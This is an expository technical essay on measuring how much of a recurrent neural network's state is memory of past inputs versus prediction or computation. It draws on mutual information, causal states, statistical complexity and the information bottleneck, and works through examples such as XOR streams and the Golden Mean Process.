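# Measuring how much of a recurrent network's state is memory of the past and how much is prediction or computation

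## What does a recurrent state hold, and what would it mean to divide it?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its recurrent state, from each step to the next. Earlier inputs can affect later outputs only through this state, so it must hold anything the network needs from the past. It also holds results the network has computed for its task. Researchers in information theory, neuroscience and machine learning have proposed several ways to measure how much of a state is a record of the past, how much bears on the future, and how much is the product of computation. Most of these proposals build on Shannon's mutual information, which stays the same when the state is rewritten in another reversible code, and this limits what dividing the state can mean.

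### One vector with two jobs

Write x_t for the input at step t and h_t for the state after that input. The network updates its state by a fixed rule,

h_t = F(h_(t-1), x_t),

and a second function, the readout, turns h_t into an output. Training adjusts both functions. Afterwards they stay constant, and only the state varies with the input. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, use the same form for agents, with x_t made up of the agent's last action and its newest observation. In an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a widely used recurrent design) two vectors pass from step to step, a cell state and an output vector, and the recurrent state is the pair.

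Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave an early demonstration of the two jobs. After each step, his network copied the activations of its hidden units, the units between input and output, into context units, which it received alongside the next input. The same activations therefore had to produce the current prediction and leave something useful for the next step. One task used a stream of 3,000 bits built in threes: two random bits, then their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. The network saw one bit at a time and had to predict the next. After 600 passes, its error dropped at every third bit, the only predictable ones. Its outputs showed that it applied the XOR rule at every step, even when the next bit was random.

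Elman found that one of the network's two hidden units became highly active when the input bits repeated and the other when they alternated, so the activations tracked a relation between inputs. This does not show how much information about the individual bits the two real-valued activations also retained. He concluded that memory in such a network is not "a separate subsystem" and is inseparable from the rest of the processing.

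The two jobs can also interfere with each other. In *Compression Through Time*, Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026) trained LSTMs to sort synthetic 150-step sequences into two classes, forcing each component of the output vector to be either −1 or +1. They then tracked the vector's entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no distinctions it draws among sequences. In networks with no signal that the end was near, entropy averaged 3.5 at both step 140 and step 150. In networks with an extra input that switched on for the last ten steps, it averaged 5.3 at step 140 and 2.5 at step 150. Kopp and colleagues suggest that the vector's "dual role" may explain this: a final readout works well from a few sharply separated values, while the updates before it need a richer context, so a network without an end signal has to compromise throughout. Networks with the signal also learned faster, approaching their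 best training accuracy after an average of 59 epochs (passes through the data) rather than 97, but this difference is uncertain because each setting had only five runs and the slower group had a spread of 49 epochs.

### The vocabulary

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

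Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

A fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits. Learning whether the roll was odd or even leaves three equally likely faces, or about 1.58 bits, so parity provides 1 bit of information about the roll. This quantity, called mutual information, is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is defined over a distribution of cases, so it has no value for a single state vector on its own.

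Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), is what A and B share for someone who already knows C. Let A and B be two separate fair bits and C their XOR. Then I(A;B) is 0, but I(A;B|C) is 1 bit, because anyone who knows C can work out B from A. The chain rule adds such terms up:

I(A,B;C) = I(A;C) + I(B;C|A).

In the same example, A alone carries no information about C, and B adds one bit once A is known, so the pair carries 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

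If someone computes Z from Y alone, with or without added randomness, then I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). This is the data processing inequality. For example, a clerk who records only the parity of each die roll keeps 1 of the roll's 2.58 bits, and no later calculation on the notes can recover the rest.

For a recurrent network's state at step t, let the past be all inputs up to and including step t, and the future be all later inputs. *On Predictive Information in RNNs* (Dong, Oktay and colleagues, 2019) defines the state's past information as I(state; past) and its future information as I(state; future). The network computes its state from the past alone, so by the data processing inequality, the state's future information cannot exceed either its past information or I(past; future), the information that past and future inputs share.

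A statistic T(X) is sufficient for a target Y when it keeps all the information that the data X contains about Y, that is, when I(T(X);Y) = I(X;Y). For estimating the bias of a coin from a hundred tosses, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias. A minimal sufficient statistic contains no information beyond what sufficiency requires. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) describes it as the encoding from which a decoder can recover the relevant information with the fewest yes-or-no questions on average.

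For an agent, one such summary is the belief, the probability distribution over the environment's hidden states given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Kaelbling et al. (1998) illustrate it with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and an agent that runs into an end wall stays put. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each non-goal square. If it moves east and does not see the goal, Bayes' rule gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four squares. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Once the agent has these four numbers, knowing more about its history would not help it work out where it is.

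The belief also has the form of a recurrent state. As Lambrechts and colleagues point out, the agent computes each new belief from the previous belief, the last action and the new observation, just as a network computes h_t from h_(t-1) and x_t. The value 0.736 is both a record of two moves that did not reach the goal and the result of applying Bayes' rule twice.

### Two states with the same bits

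A smaller case makes the difficulty exact. Let the inputs be independent fair bits, and let the required output at each step be the XOR of the last two,

y_t = x_t XOR x_(t-1).

Elman's network had learned to apply this rule. Two hand-built networks can both perform the task without error. The first keeps the raw state (x_(t-1), x_t), which is the last two inputs. The second keeps the recoded state (x_t, y_t), which is the latest input and the computed answer.

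| x_(t-1) | x_t | Output y_t | Raw state | Recoded state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both networks obey the recurrent form. When a new bit arrives, the first network drops its older bit and shifts the newer one along, so its readout has to compute the XOR. The second network computes the XOR during the update, combining the new bit with the stored previous input, and its readout only copies the second component. Neither state has spare capacity, because each must determine y_t now and preserve x_t for the next step, and y_t and x_t are two independent fair bits.

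Each state can also be computed from the other with one XOR, since x_(t-1) = x_t XOR y_t. The four possible histories of the last two steps are equally likely, and each leads to a different raw state and a different recoded state. Both states therefore have an entropy of 2 bits and hold 2 bits about the past. Both also hold exactly 1 bit about y_t, because y_t is a fair bit and either state determines it. These totals are the same for both networks, even though only the second has computed y_t.

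The tie extends beyond XOR to any two states that can each be computed from the other. By the data processing inequality, neither state can have more information than the other about any variable, so the two amounts are equal. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists this among the basic properties of mutual information: I(φ(X);ψ(Y)) = I(X;Y) for any invertible functions φ and ψ. The property also holds for continuous vectors, and *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) uses it to test an approximate formula for mutual information.

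The raw and recoded states differ in how much information each component carries about y_t. In the raw state, neither bit alone carries any, but the two together carry 1 bit. In the recoded state, the second component alone carries the whole bit. A component is just a position in the vector, so this difference is a property of the code.

### Why no share of the bits is the computation

A trained network with fixed weights and a fixed starting state is deterministic, so the same history always produces the same state. Someone who knows the past has no uncertainty left about h_t, which means that H(h_t | past) = 0 and

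I(h_t; past) = H(h_t).

Kopp and colleagues rely on this identity for their measurements. A vector of d binary units can take at most 2^d values, so for small d they could count how often each value occurred on test data and compute the entropy from the frequencies. (Their figures cover the LSTM's binary output vector. They leave out the continuous cell state, which also passes to the next step, so they are not the past information of the whole recurrent state.)

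The identity implies that all of the state's entropy is information about the past, so none is left over to count as computation. This is a problem for any attempt to split the state into a memory share and a computation share.

The bits a state holds about the answer y_t cannot be counted as its computed part, because a state can determine an answer that the network has not computed. Since the state here determines y_t, the chain rule splits its information about the past into I(past; y_t) and I(past; h_t | y_t), which are 1 bit each. The raw state gives the same split, even though the network has not computed the XOR. A researcher who measures 1 bit about y_t in a network's state therefore cannot conclude from that measurement that the network has computed y_t.

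Adding noise to the update does not make it possible to divide the state's entropy into memory and prediction or computation. H(h_t) then exceeds the information the state holds about the past, but the surplus is randomness. The XOR rule in the weights adds nothing to the entropy of the state, because it is part of F, which is the same for every input sequence.

The problem becomes extreme with real-valued states. Dong and colleagues note that a deterministic recurrent network can in theory encode infinite information about the past, up to floating-point precision, which is why they add noise to the states they measure. If an untrained network with random weights happens to send every distinct history to a distinct state, its state contains all the information the history has about the correct answer to any task defined on that history. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic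 Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the same argument about BERT, a non-recurrent language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector according to its context. If no two sentences share a vector, which they consider a mild assumption, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. They therefore asked for a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

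The best-known example is in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which compares a plain text with its encryption under a public key. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover either from the other, so both have the same mutual information with anything a reader might want to predict. But only the plain text is useful to a reader without the private key. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) criticizes mutual information because it always rates the raw data at least as highly as the best representation made from them. I think this criticism is fair for representation learning, but it doesn't show a defect in Shannon's measure, which describes what an observer with unlimited computing power could find out.

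### Three questions that get confused

Much of the confusion about memory and computation in recurrent networks comes from treating three different questions as one.

Past information measures how much history the state keeps. For a deterministic state with finitely many values, it equals the state's entropy. An older approach uses linear reconstruction, which *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) applies to state space models, a family of recurrent networks. The experimenter feeds the network random inputs and fits the linear readout that best recovers the input from τ steps ago. The quality of the fit at each delay is the memory function. Its sum over all delays is the memory capacity, which cannot exceed the number of linearly independent signals in the state.

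In the running example, with bits written as −1 and +1, this method gives the raw state a capacity of 2, because a linear readout recovers both x_t and x_(t-1) perfectly. The recoded state has a capacity of only 1, even though it also fully determines x_(t-1). Recovering that bit takes an XOR, and the best linear readout for it does no better than a constant guess. A low memory capacity can therefore mean either that the network has discarded an input or that it has kept the input in a form that a linear readout cannot recover.

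Future information measures how much of what the state keeps is relevant to future inputs. In the running example it is zero for both states, because the inputs are independent and 2 bits about the past don't help predict any future input. If the same raw-state network instead receives a stream that repeats one fair bit forever, its two components are always equal, and the state holds 1 bit about the past and 1 bit about the future. The update rule is the same in both cases, so these quantities depend on the input stream as well as the network.

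Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, distinguishes two properties of a state. A state is predictively sufficient if it gives the same forecast of future observations as the full past would. A sufficient state is minimal if it keeps as little information about the past as possible. The information bottleneck method seeks the encoding that holds the most information about the future for a given amount of information about the past. It expresses the trade-off between sufficiency and minimality as a curve against which researchers can compare a network.

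The totals for past and future information don't measure how far the network has transformed what it keeps, since they are the same for the raw and the recoded state. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) distinguishes what information a representation encodes from how it encodes it. Two families of measures are meant to capture how the information is encoded.

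Partial information decomposition divides the information that separate sources carry about a target into parts that are redundant, unique to one source, or available only from the sources together. The sources could be the components of a state, or the old state and the new input. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) applies this method to single neurons in a recurrent network, because joint mutual information measures only the total information a neuron's two inputs provide, not which input provides what.

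Measures of usable information count only what a decoder from a specified, limited family can extract. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) models such a decoder on the later layers of a network, and notes that usable information, unlike mutual information, can grow from one layer to the next. With a linear decoder, the raw state has no usable information about y_t and the recoded state has 1 bit. Both kinds of measure require a choice that Shannon's totals do not. Researchers have to decide which parts of the state count as separate sources, or which decoders to allow, and a different decision can change the answer for the same network.

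## How much of a stream's past bears on its future?

The predictive information of an input stream is the most information that any state can hold about the stream's future. To predict as well as the whole past would, a state must also hold a minimum amount of information about the past, called the stream's statistical complexity. Statistical complexity is often larger than predictive information, in which case even a perfect predictor has to hold more information about the past than about the future.

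### Entropy rate and predictive information

S(T) is the entropy of T consecutive inputs from a stationary stream, one whose statistics stay the same over time. For fair coin flips, S(T) is T bits. As T grows, S(T)/T approaches the entropy rate, h, which is also the average uncertainty about the next input given the entire past.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between past and future. For T past inputs and T′ future ones it equals

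I(past; future) = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′).

The entropy of T inputs is the sum of a part proportional to T and a remainder, S(T) = hT + S₁(T). The terms in h cancel in the predictive information, so fresh randomness adds nothing to it. As the future window grows without limit, the information that T inputs provide about the future approaches S₁(T).

The same quantity measures how much an observer gains from having seen past inputs. Someone who knows the stream's statistics and has seen N inputs needs S(N+1) − S(N) bits on average to encode the next one. This number starts above h and falls towards it as N grows. The excess over h, summed over the first T inputs, is S₁(T).

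When the past and future are both infinitely long, many authors call predictive information excess entropy. The past and future then usually have infinite entropy, even when the information they share is finite. Crutchfield and Ellison (2010), in *The Past and the Future in the Present*, therefore compute the shared information for finite stretches and let both lengths grow together.

### Three growth regimes

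Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion spins, units in a physics model that point up or down and can be read as ones and zeros. In the first chain, each spin influenced its neighbour with the same strength throughout. In the second, they redrew that strength at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, they redrew the strengths in the same way but also let distant spins influence each other, more weakly the further apart they were. Plots of S(T) were nearly straight for all three chains. The part left after subtracting the straight line, S₁(T), was constant for the first chain, grew logarithmically with T for the second, and grew as a power of T for the third.

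In the fixed chain, only the latest spin helps predict the next, so a longer record doesn't improve the prediction. The past of a periodic stream also gives only a bounded amount of information about its future, because the phase is enough to predict the rest.

Logarithmic growth appears when the stream follows a rule with unknown constants. For a process with K unknown parameters,

S₁(T) ≈ (K/2) log2 T.

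After T inputs, the error in estimating a parameter is typically proportional to 1/√T. An observer can therefore distinguish about √T values of each parameter, and specifying one of them takes about ½ log2 T bits. Quadrupling the data adds one bit per parameter.

A coin of unknown bias is the simplest case, with K = 1. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, 100 tosses give about 2.7 bits of information about all later tosses, and 10,000 tosses give about 6.0 bits.

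The logarithmic law holds only for long enough records, and the length needed depends on more than the number of parameters. Bialek and colleagues give the example of a probability density built from sin(αx), where α is the only unknown. A small sample often fits some very large, wrong value of α better than the true one, and if α can range widely, the law may not hold at any practical sample size. They also point out that S₁ does not distinguish predictability due to an unknown parameter from predictability due to long-range correlations between inputs. In some systems the two descriptions are exactly equivalent, so the same bits could count as an estimate of a hidden constant or as a memory of distant inputs.

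Predictive information grows as a power law when there is always finer detail to learn. Suppose the inputs are independent draws from an unknown smooth distribution on an interval. Estimating the distribution amounts to sorting the draws into bins. The number of bins the data can support grows as √T, and so does predictive information. Natural language may also belong in this class. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) cites work in which the predictive information of text appears to grow as the square root of its length.

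In all three regimes S₁(T) grows more slowly than T. If the entropy rate is above zero, the total entropy of the past grows in proportion to T, so the share that bears on the future shrinks towards zero. For the coin of unknown bias, 100 tosses have a total entropy of 74.9 bits, of which 2.7 bits (3.7%) are predictive. At 10,000 tosses the share is below 0.1%. Bialek and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns. They also write that "nonpredictive information is useless to the organism". That is too strong as a claim about what a predictor should keep, though it is reasonable for most of what an observer takes in.

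### Causal states and statistical complexity

To predict as well as possible, a state has to separate two histories whenever they imply different futures, but it can merge them otherwise. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) defines two histories as belonging to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. "Causal" here does not refer to the effects of interventions. The statistical complexity of the stream is the entropy of its causal states.

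Shalizi and Crutchfield give two theorems showing that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the complete history, and that no other set of states that predicts equally well has lower entropy. The second holds because any such set must subdivide the causal states, apart from histories of probability zero. A state that mixed histories from two causal states would give the same forecast for histories that require different ones. Splitting a causal state further does not harm prediction, but it stores a distinction with no bearing on the future.

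These theorems also apply to networks trained only to predict the next input. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026) prove in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States* that a state suffices for predicting the whole future if it suffices for predicting the next observation and its next value depends only on its current value and the new observation. A recurrent network whose next-step predictions are exactly right after every history must therefore hold at least as much information as the stream's statistical complexity.

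The relation to predictive information takes one line. Since the causal state captures everything that the past provides about the future,

predictive information = H(causal state) − H(causal state | future).

The last term cannot be negative, so statistical complexity is always at least as large as predictive information. Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues (2011), in *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?*, call the last term crypticity. It is the uncertainty about the present causal state that would remain for someone who saw the entire future but none of the past. (Crutchfield and colleagues had earlier used the word for a two-way total, which adds the matching gap for an observer who reconstructs the past from the future.)

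### A stream with no gap

*Optimal Causal Inference* (Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) works through both of the following streams. One repeats 0011 forever, starting at a random point in the cycle.

The last two inputs identify the phase. After 00 the stream continues 1100..., after 01 it continues 1001..., after 11 it continues 0011..., and after 10 it continues 0110... These four futures differ, so there are four causal states. Each occurs a quarter of the time, which gives a statistical complexity of 2 bits.

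Any stretch of two or more inputs also has an entropy of 2 bits, because the phase determines everything in it. The formula for predictive information gives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. The entropy rate is zero, and so is the crypticity, since the next two inputs reveal the present phase. A network that stores the last two inputs, the raw state from the running example, would hold 2 bits about the past and 2 bits about the future, so all of its memory would be predictive.

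### A stream with a gap

In the other stream, the input after a 0 is always 1, and the input after a 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Still and colleagues call this the Golden Mean Process.

Only the latest input matters for the future, so there are two causal states, "just saw 0" and "just saw 1". Every 0 follows a 1, and half of all ones lead to a 0, so zeros are half as common as ones. The two states have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the statistical complexity is

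−(1/3) log2(1/3) − (2/3) log2(2/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

The next input is a fair toss two thirds of the time and certain otherwise, so the entropy rate is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 0.667 bits. The next input is 0 a third of the time, so an observer who hasn't seen the past has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about it. Knowing the latest input reduces this to 0.667 bits. The difference, about 0.252 bits, is the information that one input provides about the next. Since each input depends only on the one before it, this is also the full predictive information.

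The best possible predictor therefore holds 0.918 bits to convey 0.252 bits about the future, and the crypticity is 0.667 bits. The crypticity is the uncertainty about the present causal state that would remain if all future inputs were known. If the next input is 0, the present one must be 1, and no uncertainty remains. If the next input is 1, which happens two thirds of the time, the present input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and later inputs don't help decide between them. The average uncertainty is therefore 2/3 × 1 bit. The predictor still has to distinguish the two cases before the next input arrives, because after a 0 the next input is certain to be 1, while after a 1 it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

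### How large the gap can be

Neither the entropy rate nor the statistical complexity determines the size of the gap. Still and colleagues also study the Even Process, in which ones occur only in runs of even length. After a 0 or a completed pair of ones, the next symbol is equally likely to be a 0 or the first 1 of a new pair. The process has two causal states, one for when a pair is incomplete and one for when it isn't, and the incomplete state has probability 1/3.

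| | 0011 repeated | No two zeros in a row | Even runs of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate (bits per input) | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Statistical complexity (bits) | 2 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Predictive information (bits) | 2 | 0.252 | 0.918 |
| Crypticity (bits) | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |

The last two columns have the same entropy rate and complexity, but the Even Process has no gap. Its causal state can always be determined from enough of its future, because the number of ones before the next 0 is odd if a pair is open and even otherwise. Short windows miss most of this predictive information. Still and colleagues find only about 0.292 bits with three past and two future inputs. The causal state must also be computed, as the parity of the number of ones since the last 0. No fixed number of stored inputs can replace it, because a run of ones can fill any window.

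At the other extreme, Crutchfield and colleagues show that predictive information can be arbitrarily small compared with the information a predictor must store. Consider a stream of bits in which each repeats the previous one with probability 0.51. The probabilities of future bits depend slightly on whether the latest bit is 0 or 1, so there are two causal states and the statistical complexity is 1 bit, but the predictive information is only about 0.0003 bits. At a probability of exactly 0.5, the causal states merge and the complexity drops to zero.

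Perfect prediction is a strict standard. In this example, a network that ignored the previous bit would fail it by only 0.0003 bits per prediction. For trained networks, a graded trade-off between memory and prediction is more useful. The information bottleneck provides one, with the causal states as its limiting case.

The coin of unknown bias also has a large gap. After 100 tosses, the best predictor must store the number of heads, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and so has an entropy of 6.66 bits. Only about 2.7 of those bits are information about later tosses. The rest record chance variation in the count. The predictor cannot discard them, because each count implies a slightly different estimate of the bias.

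### When non-predictive bits are waste

A perfect predictor's past information is at least the statistical complexity, and its future information equals the predictive information. Its non-predictive information is therefore at least the crypticity of the stream. A network trained on the stream without double zeros that has 0.667 non-predictive bits may be a perfect predictor that stores as little about the past as possible.

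Only the amount above this minimum can count as waste. Suppose a network keeps the last two inputs of that stream. The pairs 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely, so the state holds log2 3 ≈ 1.585 bits about the past. It still holds only 0.252 bits about the future, which leaves 1.333 non-predictive bits. Half of these are the crypticity. The other half are about the older input, and the network could drop them without making any prediction worse. With the last three inputs, the state would hold about 2.25 bits, and Still and colleagues calculate that the causal states need only 41% of that.

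## How does the information bottleneck separate predictive from non-predictive memory?

Statistical complexity is the least memory that allows perfect prediction, but trained networks predict imperfectly. The information bottleneck method finds the least memory needed for the level of prediction a network reaches, which gives researchers a standard for judging how well the network uses its memory. The method builds on an identity that splits the information a state holds about the past into a part that helps predict the future and a part that does not.

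### The split

A network computes its state from the past, with or without added noise. For someone who already knows the past, the future therefore adds nothing about the state, and I(state; future | past) = 0. The chain rule expands the information that the state holds about past and future together in either order:

I(state; past, future) = I(state; past) + I(state; future | past)

I(state; past, future) = I(state; future) + I(state; past | future).

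The last term of the upper line is zero, so

I(state; past) = I(state; future) + I(state; past | future).

The left side is past information, and the first term on the right is future information. The remaining term is non-predictive information, which is what someone who had seen the whole future could still learn about the past from the state.

The identity splits the amount of information the state holds about the past, not the state vector itself. In the stream without double zeros, for example, a state that stores the latest input is a single bit. It holds 0.918 bits of information about the past, of which 0.252 are predictive and 0.667 are non-predictive (the figures are rounded), but no component of the state holds just the predictive part.

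The assumption behind the proof can fail when a learner's actions change its future inputs, and *Information Bottleneck Approach to Predictive Inference* excludes such learners from the method. If noise in the learner's state affects an action, later inputs can depend on that noise, which the past does not contain. The identity still holds if the past completely determines the state.

### The objective and its equations

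Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck for compressing any source while keeping information about any target. With the past as source and the future as target, the method looks for the encoder, p(state | past), that minimises

I(state; past) − β I(state; future).

The parameter β sets the trade-off between memory and prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, describe it as giving up 1/β bits of prediction for each bit of memory saved. When β is 1 or less, the best state stores no information about the past, because each bit of memory can add at most one bit of prediction.

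An optimal encoder satisfies three equations. In the form that Still and colleagues use for time series, rewritten here in bits, with s standing for one value of the state, they are

p(s | past) = p(s) 2^(−βD) / Z

p(s) = Σ p(s | past) p(past)

p(future | s) = Σ p(future | past) p(past | s).

The sums run over all pasts, and Z makes the probabilities for each past add up to 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast from the full past and the forecast from s alone. It gives the average number of extra bits needed to encode the actual future with a code designed for the forecast from s. The top equation assigns each past mostly to state values whose forecasts resemble its own. The other two use those assignments to compute each value's probability and forecast. Because the assignments in turn depend on these probabilities and forecasts, the algorithm starts from a guess and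 cycles through the equations until all three hold.

The stream without double zeros can be worked by hand, using two state values, "flag" and "no flag", and β = 3.15. The starting guess for the encoder flags every 0 and never a 1, which reproduces the causal states. After a 0, the next input is always 1. The flag's forecast matches this, so its D is 0, while the forecast for "no flag" is a fair toss, so its D is 1 bit. The weights for a history ending in 0 are therefore 1/3 for the flag and 2/3 × 2^(−3.15) ≈ 0.075 for no flag, and the new encoder flags a 0 with probability 0.82. It still never flags a 1, because a 0 can follow a 1 but has zero probability under the flag's forecast, which makes D infinite. Further cycles lower the probability of flagging a 0 to 0.72 and then 0.66, and it settles at 0.50.

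The resulting state misses half of the zeros. It holds 0.317 bits about the past and 0.109 bits about the future, which is 0.60 bits less memory and 0.14 bits less prediction than the causal states hold. At this β, the lost prediction counts as 0.45 bits.

The result depends on the initial encoder. If it distinguishes the two histories only faintly, the same equations at the same β produce a state that holds no information, even though the half-flagging state scores better. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* explains that the objective is not convex, so no search of this kind is sure to find the global optimum. Still and colleagues begin with extreme compression and raise β in small steps. This procedure, called deterministic annealing, helps the search but doesn't guarantee the optimum.

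### The information plane

The information plane plots past information on the horizontal axis and future information on the vertical axis, with each state as one point. No point can lie above the diagonal or above the stream's predictive information. The frontier is the most future information any encoder can achieve for each amount of past information. It flattens as memory grows, and its slope at the solution for a given β is 1/β.

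A state's inefficiency is its horizontal distance from the frontier, which is the past information it holds beyond the minimum needed for the same future information. This is smaller than its non-predictive information whenever the frontier lies below the diagonal. Suppose a network's state copies the latest input from the stream without double zeros, but noise flips the copy 10% of the time. The state holds 0.479 bits about the past and 0.125 bits about the future, so 0.354 bits are non-predictive. Among encoders with the same future information, the one that holds the least past information flags about 56% of zeros and no ones, and it holds 0.368 bits. The noisy copy's inefficiency is the difference, 0.111 bits. The other 0.243 non-predictive bits are the minimum for any state that predicts this stream equally well.

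The shape of the frontier depends on the stream. Still and colleagues computed it for several streams, using the last three inputs as the past and the next two as the future. For 0011 repeated, the frontier runs along the diagonal, so even less accurate models need one bit of memory for each bit of predictive information. The best two-state model only records whether the next two inputs will match or differ, which takes one bit of memory and provides one bit about the future.

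They also used a stream like Elman's, with two random bits followed by their XOR, for an observer who does not know where the triples begin. To predict as well as possible, the observer must remember everything in the last three inputs. That memory is 2.98 bits, but it provides only 0.230 bits about the next two inputs. The best four-state model stores 33% as much and captures half of that predictive information. Capturing 90% takes about 70% of the memory. A network that stored 70% as much as an optimal predictor could be almost as good on this stream, but on 0011 it would lose 30% of the available predictive information.

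### When prediction is paramount

As β grows, the factor 2^(−βD) becomes negligible for every state value except the one with the closest forecast, so the assignments become deterministic. If the number of states is unrestricted, every history can have a state whose forecast matches its own exactly. Still and colleagues prove that the solution in this limit is the set of causal states, with one state for each distinct forecast. For a stream with finite statistical complexity, the frontier ends at the causal states.

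This result requires a penalty on memory as well as a reward for prediction. On the stream without double zeros, a state that holds the latest input, the last two or the last three has the same 0.252 bits about the future, so prediction alone cannot separate them. With the penalty, at any finite β, the state with two inputs scores lower than the causal states by the equivalent of 0.667/β bits of future information. That difference shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero, so the limit selects the smallest of the perfect predictors. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that prediction has to come first, because minimising memory first leaves a single state that predicts nothing.

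Ordinary training on prediction error does not explicitly penalize memory, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a well-trained network to discard old inputs. A network can predict perfectly and still have a large inefficiency.

Shalizi and Crutchfield call the linear trade-off and the choice of β ad hoc. They recommend the bottleneck for lossy compression but prefer causal states for describing the computation intrinsic to a natural process. Still and colleagues answer that the limit theorem greatly strengthens the case for the trade-off. The theorem does this only for the limit, since it gives no reason to prefer one finite β over another. The choice of β hardly matters for measuring a network's inefficiency, because the frontier is a property of the stream and β only labels points on it.

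### The Gaussian case

*Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) derives an exact formula for the frontier when the source and target are jointly Gaussian. In this case, the best state is a linear function of the source plus Gaussian noise.

Take a stream in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise, scaled so that the values have a variance of 1. Consecutive values have a correlation of 0.9, and only the latest value matters for the future. The latest value explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance of the next, which leaves 19%, so the ceiling on future information is

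−½ log2(0.19) ≈ 1.20 bits.

An optimal state is the latest value plus noise. If it holds m bits about the past, it accounts for a share 1 − 2^(−2m) of the latest value's variance, and for 0.81 times that share of the next value's variance. Its future information is therefore

−½ log2(1 − 0.81(1 − 2^(−2m))).

| Variance of added noise | Past information (bits) | Future information (bits) | Non-predictive information (bits) |
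|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1/15 | 2 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 1/63 | 3 | 1.15 | 1.85 |

The third bit of memory adds only 0.12 bits of prediction. The frontier approaches 1.20 bits but never reaches it, because reaching it would require storing the exact real value, which takes infinitely many bits. All three states in the table are on the frontier and have zero inefficiency, although most of the last one's memory is non-predictive.

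With several dimensions, the optimal encoder adds directions of the source one at a time as β rises. Each direction corresponds to an eigenvalue λ of a matrix built from the covariances. This λ is the share of variance in that direction that remains unexplained once the target is known. Chechik and colleagues show that a direction enters the state when β exceeds 1/(1 − λ). Consider two independent streams of the kind above, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5. Their λ values are 0.19 and 0.75, so they enter at β of about 1.23 and 4. The optimal state keeps 1.84 bits about the more predictable stream before it keeps anything about the other.

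What can be predicted depends on the dynamics. *Optimal prediction with resource constraints using the information bottleneck* (2021) applies the same trade-off to moving objects and finds that how useful position is for prediction, relative to velocity, depends on the parameters of the motion.

### From encoders to dynamical systems

In 2009, Creutzig, Globerson and Tishby extended the Gaussian solution to systems driven by external inputs. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes their past-future information bottleneck as a trade-off between compressing past inputs and predicting future outputs. The version discussed so far predicts future inputs instead.

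Chung and Tiomkin (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Past-Future Information Bottleneck*, restate the set-up for a linear system with input u_t, internal state x_t and output y_t:

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B u_t, y_t = C x_t + D u_t.

Here A, B, C and D are fixed matrices. The analysis sets all inputs after step t to zero, so future outputs depend only on past inputs. A matrix H maps the list of past inputs to the list of future outputs. In the simplest case, x_(t+1) = a x_t + u_t with y_t = x_t, every future output is a power of a times the sum u_t + a u_(t-1) + a² u_(t-2) + ..., so this one number summarises a past of any length. In larger systems, the optimal state uses more dimensions as β grows, and the number rises in steps, so choosing β also sets the size of the reduced model.

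Chung and Tiomkin describe a problem that is also relevant to recurrent networks. In a real linear system, the effect of an input on an output depends only on the delay between them, so many entries of H must be equal. The standard bottleneck solution lets every entry vary independently, which generally breaks this pattern. No linear state-space system of any size can then produce the compressed map, and forcing the map back into a valid form loses predictive information. Chung and Tiomkin instead search only among valid maps, and report better state estimation and control in simulations.

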